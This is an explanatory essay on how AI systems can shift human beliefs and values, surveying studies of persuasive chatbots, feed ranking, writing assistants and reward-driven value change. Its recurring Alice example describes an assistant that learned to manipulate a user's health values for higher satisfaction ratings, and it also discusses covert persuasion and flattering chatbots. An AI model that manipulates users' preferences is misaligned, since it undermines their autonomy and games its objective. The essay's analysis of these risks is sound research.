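# How advanced AI changes human values, and what this means for aligning AI to them

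## Why human values are a moving target for AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Developers usually find out what people prefer and train a system to deliver it, taking those preferences as given. But people's preferences change over a lifetime, and sometimes within a week, and an AI system that someone consults every day can contribute to the change. Economists call preferences endogenous when they are partly shaped by the system meant to serve them. An alignment goal based on endogenous preferences therefore changes over time, partly because of the AI itself.

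*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a woman named Alice. For health reasons, Alice tells her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Such conflicts between earlier and later wishes are familiar, but in this case the assistant caused the change. Its developers had trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat vegetables. So it soothed her, and she changed her mind. She now eats fast food routinely, is content, and approves of how the assistant has treated her, though she would have been horrified when she gave the first instruction.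 Whether the assistant is aligned with Alice depends on whether it is judged by her earlier values or by the current ones, which it helped to create.

### Preferences, values and what training records

A preference is a person's ranking of options, such as salad over a burger tonight. It may rest on beliefs about where the options lead. A value, such as health or honesty, is something a person cares about for its own sake, or a lasting standard by which they judge options. People hold several preferences and values at once, and these conflict. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort them into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Alice may crave a burger, aim to lower her cholesterol, think of herself as someone who keeps resolutions, and value her health, all at the same time.

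An AI system's objective is the quantity that developers design or train it to increase. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward model is a separate model that gives a numerical prediction of how highly a person would rate an output.

These parts come together in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. Developers take a language model that already writes fluently, have it produce several answers to the same request, and ask human raters which answer is better. They then fit the reward model to a large collection of such comparisons. The standard assumption is that a rater's chance of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*:

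$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of one point gives answer A about a 73 per cent chance. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The raters are no longer involved at this stage, but the judgements they made on particular days, about particular answers, still affect how the system is trained.

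The word "preference" makes the content of those judgements sound clearer than it is. A method that assumes people act sensibly on their preferences will infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues use this and similar cases to argue that reward learning picks up beliefs, moods and biases along with values, and cannot reliably separate them. Together these make up a person's evaluative state, which is everything in them that affects how they judge an outcome at a given time. Formal models write it as θ. Raters also read answers before comparing them, so an answer can flatter or persuade them before they score it.

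### Changed beliefs and changed values

*1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) distinguishes cases in which only a person's beliefs change from cases in which their values change. Someone who likes chocolates and believes there are some in a yellow box will want the box. If they learn that it is empty, they lose interest in it but like chocolates as much as before. In another case, Anna used to eat meat but became a vegetarian after coming to see animals as beings whose interests count morally. Unlike the person who wanted the box, Anna changed what she values.

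Alice's preference may have changed because her beliefs changed or because her values did. If the soothing remarks convinced her that fast food does little harm, accurate information might change her preference back. If she came to care less about her health, that information could leave her order unchanged. The two cases call for different remedies, since a belief can be checked against the facts, but there is no similar test for a changed value that everyone would accept. In both cases she orders fast food and gives a satisfied rating, so the rating that training records doesn't distinguish between them.

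As Dietrich and List (2009) describe it in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, standard rational choice theory avoids this problem by assuming that a person's fundamental preferences are fixed and that only new information changes their choices. In their alternative model, each option has many dimensions, only some of which motivate the person at a given time. A dinner, for instance, has a price, a taste and an effect on the arteries. If Alice stops caring about her arteries, her ranking of dinners changes even though she has learned nothing new about the dinners. An AI assistant could cause this by steering conversation away from her health, without saying anything false.

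Beliefs and values can't be separated perfectly, because new information can also change a person's values. For example, reading a single report about a slaughterhouse may change how much someone cares about animals, as well as what they know about slaughterhouses.

### The argument and what would count against it

The case that value change is a problem for alignment has four premises.

1. People's values have causes, among them the evidence they see, the incentives they face and the institutions they live under.
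2. A highly capable AI changes those causes widely and quickly.
3. An alignment goal defined by human preferences must say whose preferences count, at what time, and under what influences.
4. Each simple way of saying so fails in some cases.

If all four hold, developers cannot rely only on setting an AI's objective in advance to match people's current preferences (fixed-objective alignment). They also need to judge which influences on people are acceptable.

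The least controversial step in the argument is that values have causes. Kanwal and Tran survey decades of evidence for this: people who grow up in economic security hold different values from people who grow up in scarcity, people come to like an option more after choosing it (mostly when their liking was weak or uncertain to begin with), and schools deliberately cultivate tolerance and self-control. Ammann adds that nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations they have never conceived of, and they cannot have held a view of those all along. The views they form can depend on what happens to them. A child who hates violence may grow up a pacifist, or may decide that only a state with a monopoly on force keeps violence down. This counts against the reply that the values were latent from the start, since latent values would have to develop the same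 way whatever happened.

Evidence that people reach the same values regardless of what they see and what others reward would count against this premise. So would a successful version of the programme that the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker set out in 1977, which explained even addiction and fashion by stable tastes under changing prices and information. Economists can usually build such a model for a given case, but that doesn't show it is the right model. Even if Stigler and Becker were right, a narrower version of the argument would still hold, because people's preferences over actual options would change with their beliefs, and raters report those preferences.

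The claim about highly capable AI is easier to challenge. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) brings together experiments that provide some support. In one, writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These experiments found effects on beliefs and opinions, so it is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that AI can also change values. The rest of the support comes from the scale at which AI can operate. One assistant can talk with a larger part of a population than a teacher or a newspaper reaches, and its developer can change its manner for all of them in a single update.

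Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology" challenges the premise that AI will change human values widely and quickly. They argue that people and institutions will mediate AI's effects, as they did with earlier technologies. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts this but replies that institutions themselves adapt to new capabilities and incentives, and can create new risks as they do. The reply is fair, but it supports wide change better than quick change, because institutions tend to adapt slowly. Evidence that the measured effects fade within weeks of ordinary life, or that the influences of many different systems cancel out, would seriously weaken the premise.

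Developers need to specify whose preferences they are aligning AI to, when, and under what influences, even where no AI is influencing those preferences. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 choices, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the details reshuffled so that participants would not recognise them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the same scenario changed about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the trade-offs were harder. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time by weighing fewer features of the patients, while others seemed merely erratic. Much of the inconsistency is probably noise, because the figure includes repeats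 within a single session, when a change of values is unlikely. Even so, training on Monday's answers will produce a somewhat different system from training on those given the following Friday, and Keswani and colleagues ask which set of answers, if either, should take priority.

Some situations don't require this choice. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively unambiguous if at least one policy is best according to every evaluative state the person could come to have. Telling a driver that the bridge ahead has collapsed is probably an example. If most of what people ask of AI were also unambiguous, the premise would be true but would matter little. The premise also applies only to goals that refer to preferences, and some proposals rely on fair procedures instead. Großmann finds these proposals more plausible than a search for the one correct set of values, but points out that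 somebody still has to define a fair procedure.

The main evidence for the last premise is a comparison of eight candidate objectives by Carroll and colleagues. Each objective either rewards influence that the person may have good reason to object to, or is so cautious that in many settings the AI's best option is to do nothing. The demonstrations are toy examples with a handful of states and actions, so they show that failures exist but not how common they are. An objective for which nobody could find a failure would refute the premise, and good evidence that the failures hardly ever arise in deployed systems would make it much less worrying. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose future self has authority.

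### Chosen, rewarded and accidental influence

In the Alice story nobody set out to make her eat fast food, which matters for anyone who would like to prevent such outcomes.

Influence is deliberate when somebody wants to change people in a particular way and builds or instructs a system to do it. Advertisers, political campaigns, teachers, therapists and governments that run "nudge" programmes all do this. Such influence can be entirely welcome. Alice's original instruction, for example, was a request to influence her future behaviour.

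A system can also learn to influence people because training rewards the results. Suppose developers reward a video recommender for clicks over a period long enough for its early choices to affect later ones. Users' tastes are then part of the environment that affects the reward, so a policy that shifts them toward tastes that produce more clicks scores higher. This can happen without the developers intending or noticing it. The soothing of Alice is an example. Chatbots that flatter their users may be another. Carroll and colleagues call that pattern consistent with their analysis, and a stronger claim would not be justified, since a chatbot may simply have copied agreeable habits from its training text.

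Then there is influence as a side effect, which nobody chose and no reward favours. Tomašev and colleagues model one form of it. Each simulated user has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate *M* of the user's values *V*, built up from past behaviour. Because the assistant acts on that estimate, and the user relies on the assistant, the user's values shift at every step by

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(M - V)$$

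where α stands for how strongly the assistant's behaviour pulls on the user. Since *M* lags behind *V*, the pull is towards the person's own past. A user who has begun to care about something new keeps receiving help suited to who they were last year. The pull is an assumption of the model and nobody has yet measured its size, but it brings out something easy to miss: an assistant can interfere with a person's values by holding them still, and the better it fits its picture of the person, the stronger the interference.

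A ban on manipulation that depends on finding intent would catch only deliberate manipulation. Changing the rewards used in training may address manipulation that systems learn but leave side effects in place, and these can be detected only by measuring how users change over time. Carroll and colleagues say that it is already straightforward to build a system that pushes people towards a chosen outcome, but much harder to build one that avoids unwanted influence.

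### Fixed words, moving target

An objective can keep the same wording while the thing it refers to changes. Suppose an engineer tells a heating system to keep a room at whatever temperature the occupants find comfortable. The system can succeed by warming the room, but it can also succeed, and save fuel, by lowering the temperature so gradually that the occupants get used to the cold. The instruction "Do what Alice prefers" works the same way. It is a tracking objective, which means it always refers to her current preferences, including any that the AI assistant has given her. Comparing the assistant's code before and after her preferences changed would not reveal the shift, because the instruction would be the same.

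Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, and for decades the worry was mostly about stating that purpose correctly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) called for researchers from several disciplines to study the issue together, and in 2023 Ammann named it the value change problem. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues modelled it mathematically, using a class of decision processes in which the AI's actions can alter how a person evaluates outcomes. Kanwal and Tran proposed in January 2026 that alignment should govern how preferences develop over time instead of merely satisfying them. In November 2026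 Großmann described how an AI system, once in use, may influence the preferences and values by which people will later judge it, and called this "performative target shift", after the study of predictions that change what they predict.

An objective that refers to human values can be read in at least four ways, and Alice's assistant would behave differently under each. If the objective refers to the values she held when she gave the first instruction, the assistant refuses the fast food. It has no reason to try to change her mind, but it would keep refusing even if she had changed it herself for excellent reasons. If the objective refers to her values as they change, the assistant respects her new wishes and has every reason to keep soothing her. A third reading refers to what she would have wanted without the AI. The assistant then gets no credit for soothing her, but it also gets none for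 helping her values develop in ways she would be glad of. And even without the AI, Alice might have drifted back to burgers under the influence of advertising and a long commute.

The last reading appeals to the values Alice would hold if she reflected with full information, enough time and no pressure. Nobody can observe this hypothetical Alice. *Recognising the importance of preference change* also points out that the requirements of full information and freedom from pressure are themselves preferences about how to form preferences, so someone has to choose the conditions before the reflection can start.

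## How AI changes what people see and believe

Alice's assistant steered her towards fast food by talking about some things and leaving out others. AI systems can influence people in at least five ways. They choose and rank what people see, summarise it, argue with people, supply words for their writing, and help to create new facts and options for people to judge. All of these usually change beliefs first. It is harder to show that they also change values, because most experiments measure opinions about policies, which depend on both beliefs and values.

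Researchers often report such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. In a group of 100 people, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone in the middle past about four others, and a shift of 0.36 would move them past about fourteen.

### Selecting and ranking information

In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts, moved some posts up and hid others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in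 a conservative direction. They gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and were more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their dislike of the other party did not measurably change.

The algorithmic feed showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists than the chronological feed, and it promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. Users who switched to it began to follow more accounts of conservative activists. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on opinions, probably because people kept following the same accounts. If so, turning the algorithm off does not undo its influence, which may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from doing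 so. However, only 24 per cent of users had started on the chronological feed, which they had to choose actively, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the survey missed.

Ranking can affect values by changing what people pay attention to. Someone who reads about crime every morning may come to give safety more weight against privacy, even if each report is accurate and they learn little from it. This fits Dietrich and List's account, in which a person's preferences change when different features of the options start to motivate them. The change in policy priorities on X is the closest of these results to a change in values, though people may put crime first only because they believe it is rising. A feed can also lead people to follow new accounts, so that they see every day what a different group of people does and approves of.

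Changing how feeds rank posts can also reduce hostility. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to compare five alternative rankings with the platforms' normal ones, among 9,386 people using Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American election. One alternative replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, whereas in recent decades it has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year. The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

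That is a small effect, and with ten main outcomes there was a fair chance that at least one would look significant by luck. But Piccardi and colleagues had earlier found a similar reduction of 2.1 degrees on X, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The extension did not work on phone apps, and it left the feeds of participants' friends unchanged, so Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made the same change for everyone.

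### Summarising information

People often read an AI summary instead of the original, whereas a feed leaves the original posts available. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what a proposed housing law would do, and the answer mentions four of its forty likely consequences. If such summaries usually give the number of new flats but rarely mention the families who would have to move, a reader could get a lopsided picture without believing anything false. After years of reading such summaries, the reader may also care less about displacement, because they are rarely reminded of it.

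*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes a rough laboratory analogue of how AI changes what people believe. Participants chose character traits for men and women, first without help and then with short character descriptions that ChatGPT had written from a few traits. Descriptions that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that went against the stereotypes reversed the pattern. The effect was large, but participants may have just relied on the description in front of them. To show that participants' views of men and women had changed, the researchers would have to test them later without the descriptions.

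People also defer to an AI's judgement about evidence they can see for themselves. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether twelve faces were mostly sad or mostly happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer about 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3 per cent when it agreed. People reading an AI's summary have less chance to resist its judgement, because they usually haven't seen the original material.

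### Arguing in conversation

The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then talked for about 14 minutes with either an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

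The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best could win £1,000, and the 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
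| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved slightly, but still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it match a human debater's length and speed, writing about 55 words per message after a 92-second wait instead of its usual 294 words in under a second.

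This suggests that AI's advantage comes mainly from how much it can say. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the experimental groups, the average number of claims correlated strongly with how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. But the limit also changed the length and speed of the responses, so the experiment can't show that the number of claims alone was responsible.

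Some evidence also suggests that more information does not always make a chatbot more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven AI models on 19,145 people. A chatbot raised support for cheaper in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But when the researchers told one model, GPT-4.1, to rely on information, its average effect across the issues tested fell from about 17 points to 13.

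If people change their views because they hear many factual claims, much of the change is probably in their beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that accurate claims can leave people better informed. An argument can affect values more directly by raising a consideration the listener has never weighed, as happened with Anna and the interests of animals. Ratings of a policy aren't enough to tell whether people's beliefs or their values have changed.

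Behaviour is not a reliable guide to values either. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from animal welfare to nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. The effect on signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause, many of whom were probably acting on a value they already held.

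The effects on attitudes also fade. When 2,782 people from the debating experiments rated the same policies again five to ten months after a single quarter-hour conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Moral judgements after two weeks

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to change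 their judgement without telling them. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts once more.

The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings, which came from only 26 people in this analysis, rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings in the control condition stayed near 5.5.

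Unfortunately, ratings could move in the same directions with no persuasion at all. A rating reflects both a person's settled view and whatever affects the answer on the day, such as mood or a slip of attention. Very high ratings are more likely than average to have had an upward nudge from chance, and the nudge is unlikely to recur. A second rating therefore tends to be lower, and very low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. This is regression to the mean. If *m* is the average rating, *x* is a person's first rating and *r* is the correlation between ratings on two occasions, the expected second rating is

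$$m + r\,(x - m)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the average is 5.6 and the correlation is 0.7. People who start at 7.5 would then give about 6.9 the second time, close to the 6.8 that Teng and colleagues found after two weeks. People who start at 3.2 would give about 3.9, well short of the 4.7 in the experiment. With these numbers, regression to the mean could explain nearly all the lasting leniency but only part of the lasting strictness.

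A flat average in the control condition doesn't rule this out. That average began near the middle of the scale because it combined high and low ratings, so falls in the high ratings would largely cancel out rises in the low ones. The overall "persuasion index" has a similar flaw. In the persuasion condition it counts movement in the direction the chatbot was pushing, which is also the direction of regression, whereas in the control condition it counts increases.

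Teng and colleagues address the problem in their supplementary material by splitting the control ratings into those above and those below 5. Immediately after the conversations, the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had moved significantly more than control ratings on the same side of the scale (*p* = 0.045 for high ratings and 0.008 for low ones). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect. But participants in the control condition spent the five minutes talking about something else, and may have repeated the number they remembered. Discussing the act, even without any attempt to persuade them, might have led them to think again and give a less extreme rating.

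The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up, high control ratings also fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered barely changed. Teng and colleagues take this to show that persuasion lasted, but it could equally mean that the control ratings were falling toward the ratings the chatbot had lowered. They do not report the comparison that matters, which is between the total change from first rating to follow-up in the chatbot condition and the same change in control ratings that started equally high or low. For low ratings, the difference between conditions after the conversation was not significant.

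A better experiment would randomly assign the chatbot to argue for a stricter or a more lenient judgement. Some people who began with high ratings would then hear arguments for being even stricter, and regression to the mean would affect both groups alike. The experiment would also test new cases, to see whether people had become more lenient about favouritism in general, which is closer to a change in values than a softer judgement of this one manager.

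### Persuasive power and exposure

In most of these experiments, people discuss a topic because researchers have asked them to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and at most once per conversation. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

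Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to every group's home page, but by the end 40 per cent of the covert group had still never seen the chatbot mention basic income.

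These results are compatible with those of the debating experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of having a persuasive conversation. The effect in ordinary use also depends on how often people have such conversations, and many people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. According to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting.

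Rarity is not the whole explanation, though. The covert instruction raised the share of people who met its argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an effect of about 0.068 standard deviations for the people reached. If they had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been

$$0.51 \times 0.36 \approx 0.18$$

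which is about five times the measured 0.034. So people's failure to meet the argument at all explains roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the small effect on those who did meet it explains the other factor of five. Typically only 54 words in a covert conversation dealt with basic income, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. Some of the effect had probably also worn off by the final survey.

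Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid the same participants to chat about social media with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Their attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The effect was larger when the whole conversation was about the topic.

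A company could try to increase the effect by raising a topic more often or arguing harder, but users might notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a developer that trained a model to persuade might have a larger effect. The low exposure they found also applies only to one topic in a chatbot, whereas a slanted feed affects users whenever they scroll.

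### Supplying the words people write with

A writing assistant that suggests how to finish a sentence also avoids much of the exposure problem, since the writer has already chosen the subject. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and were more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

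More recent work suggests that warnings are not enough to prevent this. Teng and colleagues report that Williams-Ceci and colleagues found in 2026 that biased assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when people had been told about the bias. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how the influence works as people write, again with an assistant that takes a side on social media. The assistant's suggestions appear at the cursor, as in many email programs and word processors, so writers have to consider each suggestion even if they reject it, perhaps before forming an idea of their own. This happens whether or not the bias is explicit, so an assistant could shift opinions even if its developer didn't intend it to take a side.

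Writing with an AI assistant may change people's values more easily than reading AI text does, because people treat what they write as their own. The earlier finding that people come to like an option more after choosing it suggests how this could happen. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence about loyalty, edits it and signs it has in a sense chosen it, and may later see loyalty as one of their values. This is plausible, but the experiments with writing assistants measured opinions on public issues rather than lasting values.

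AI writing assistance also affects readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that readers saw writers and their opinions differently through AI-assisted text than through the writers' own words, even though the writers had edited and approved the assisted text. If such changes run in the same direction across many writers, readers will get a false picture of what other people think. People partly learn what is normal or admirable from those around them, so a distorted picture of others' values could in time change their own.

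### Creating new facts and options

AI can also change values by changing the world itself, without giving anyone a slanted picture of it. Universal basic income is an example. Velez and colleagues chose it partly because people in the AI industry have supported research into it as a response to jobs lost to AI. If AI did eliminate many jobs, support for basic income might rise sharply even if no chatbot argued for it. At first, people could be changing only their beliefs about what the policy would achieve. But those who had seen capable, hard-working neighbours lose their jobs might also stop thinking that an income should have to be earned.

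New options can force people to form values where they previously had none. Before mechanical ventilators, doctors seldom had to ask whether a patient was alive if their heart was still beating but their brain had permanently stopped working. Once ventilators made such cases common, families and hospitals had to extend older ideas about life and death to a case those ideas had never covered. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death.

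A capable AI could quickly create many such cases, for instance by developing new medical treatments or programs that imitate a dead relative. There is no obvious way to measure this influence by experiment, since the option that prompts the judgement did not exist beforehand. This kind of influence is also the hardest to object to in general, because a ban on presenting people with new facts would rule out most of science and whatever people might learn from it about their own values.

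### Years of evidence that leans one way

The debating and basic-income experiments don't test what would happen if nearly every source a person uses leaned the same way for years. After talking with a persuasive AI, Hackenburg and colleagues' participants went back to their usual newspapers, friends and feeds, some of which probably pulled them back towards their earlier views. That pull might be much weaker if a few similar AI models wrote the news summaries, ranked the feeds and answered the follow-up questions.

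Repetition could matter as much as agreement between sources. Suppose each conversation moves a person by *s* points, and a share *k* of any accumulated shift remains when the next conversation takes place. If every conversation is equally effective, the total shift settles at

$$\frac{s}{1-k}$$

just after each conversation. Take the 12.9-point effect and assume that it fades at a constant rate to 1.9 points over ten months. With one conversation a year, the total would level off at about 14 points. With one a month, it would reach about 74 points, which is more than most people could move on a 100-point scale. The assumption of equal effects must therefore fail somewhere, as people run out of room to move or get bored with the argument. But nobody knows how much a tenth or a fiftieth conversation adds.

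Evidence from Velez and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that small influences simply add up. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings to bring up basic income had an average of about 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. However, the study covered only a few conversations about one policy over eight weeks, so we can infer little from it about the effect of thousands of small influences that all support the same general outlook.

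Influence on that scale would be hard to measure with ordinary experiments. They compare people who were exposed to an influence with people who were not, and if AI changes what a whole society reads, it affects the comparison group too. Researchers could compare regions or countries that adopt a system at different times, though these places would also differ in many other ways. Velez and colleagues also suggest that outsiders could audit chatbots by repeatedly asking them the same questions and checking whether the answers become more political. Such audits should detect a company changing its chatbot's instructions before an election, but they would miss a slant that all the major systems had shared from the start.

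## How AI changes what people are rewarded for

AI can change how much people value diligence by changing what diligent people gain, even if nobody argues for or against diligence. But a reward can also change what people do without changing what they value. Someone who comes to work early for a bonus may go back to coming late when the bonus ends. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) surveys how economic institutions shape people, and uses "preferences" in a broad sense that includes values. It counts a reward as having changed someone's preferences if they keep up the new behaviour in situations where nobody rewards it.

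### How rewards become values

Practice at a task can change attitudes that seem unrelated to it. In an experiment that Bowles describes, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke had people work on different sets of tasks for less than four hours. Their views shifted even on the individual's place in society, which the researchers never mentioned. Jobs give people years of such practice. Melvin Kohn and colleagues found that men in the United States, Japan and Poland who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in bringing up children. When Kohn's team followed workers over time, they found that jobs affected workers' values and that values also affected which jobs workers had. In Sweden, where employers experimented with redesigning jobs between 1968 and 1974, workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.

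People also justify to themselves what they do for a reward. The psychologist Leon Festinger gave the example of a factory worker who becomes a foreman. He now gives orders that clash with opinions he formed as a worker, and he can end this discomfort by adopting the opinions of other foremen. A teacher who believes that pupils deserve a human reader, but starts saving ten hours a week by having AI mark their essays, may likewise end the discomfort by changing that belief.

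Other people's rewards matter too, because people copy those who do well. After studying a Mexican village, Erich Fromm and Michael Maccoby concluded that economic change can make former misfits the most successful people in a community. Others then imitate them, and the former misfits gain the power to change laws and schools, which shape the next generation.

Parents and teachers prepare children for the economy around them. Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies and found that a society's economy alone was a good guide to whether adults pressed children towards obedience or independence. Stratified farming societies tended to stress obedience, while hunter-gatherers tended to stress independence. In two American studies from the early 1970s, workplace supervisors and high-school teachers gave better ratings or grades to people whose peers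 called them dependable and persevering, and worse ones to those whose peers called them creative and independent. As Bowles points out, this doesn't show that schools produce the traits they reward.

Bowles concedes that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. Kohn's research and the research on the Swedish workforce are the most persuasive because they follow the same people over time. A comparison of herders and farmers suggests that a common type of work can also affect the values of people who do other work. Herders valued independent action more than farmers did, but farmers in mainly herding tribes valued it almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes. If AI transforms most jobs, people whose jobs stay the same could still adopt values that suit the transformed jobs.

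### Payments that displace moral motives

A reward can also weaken a value that people already hold. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. The researchers counted late pickups for four weeks. Six centres, which they had picked at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, a little under three dollars, for delays of ten minutes or more. The other four announced nothing. Twelve weeks later the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the count went on for another four weeks. These are the average numbers of late pickups per centre per week:

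| Centres | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine roughly doubled lateness, and lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned it into a service with a price, and parents still saw it as a service when the price fell to zero. But they also offer an explanation that involves no moral change. The contract didn't cover lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually expel their child. A small fine showed them that the centre was lenient, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini could not decide between the two explanations, so the best-known example of a payment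 destroying a moral motive may only show that parents learned that the centres were lenient.

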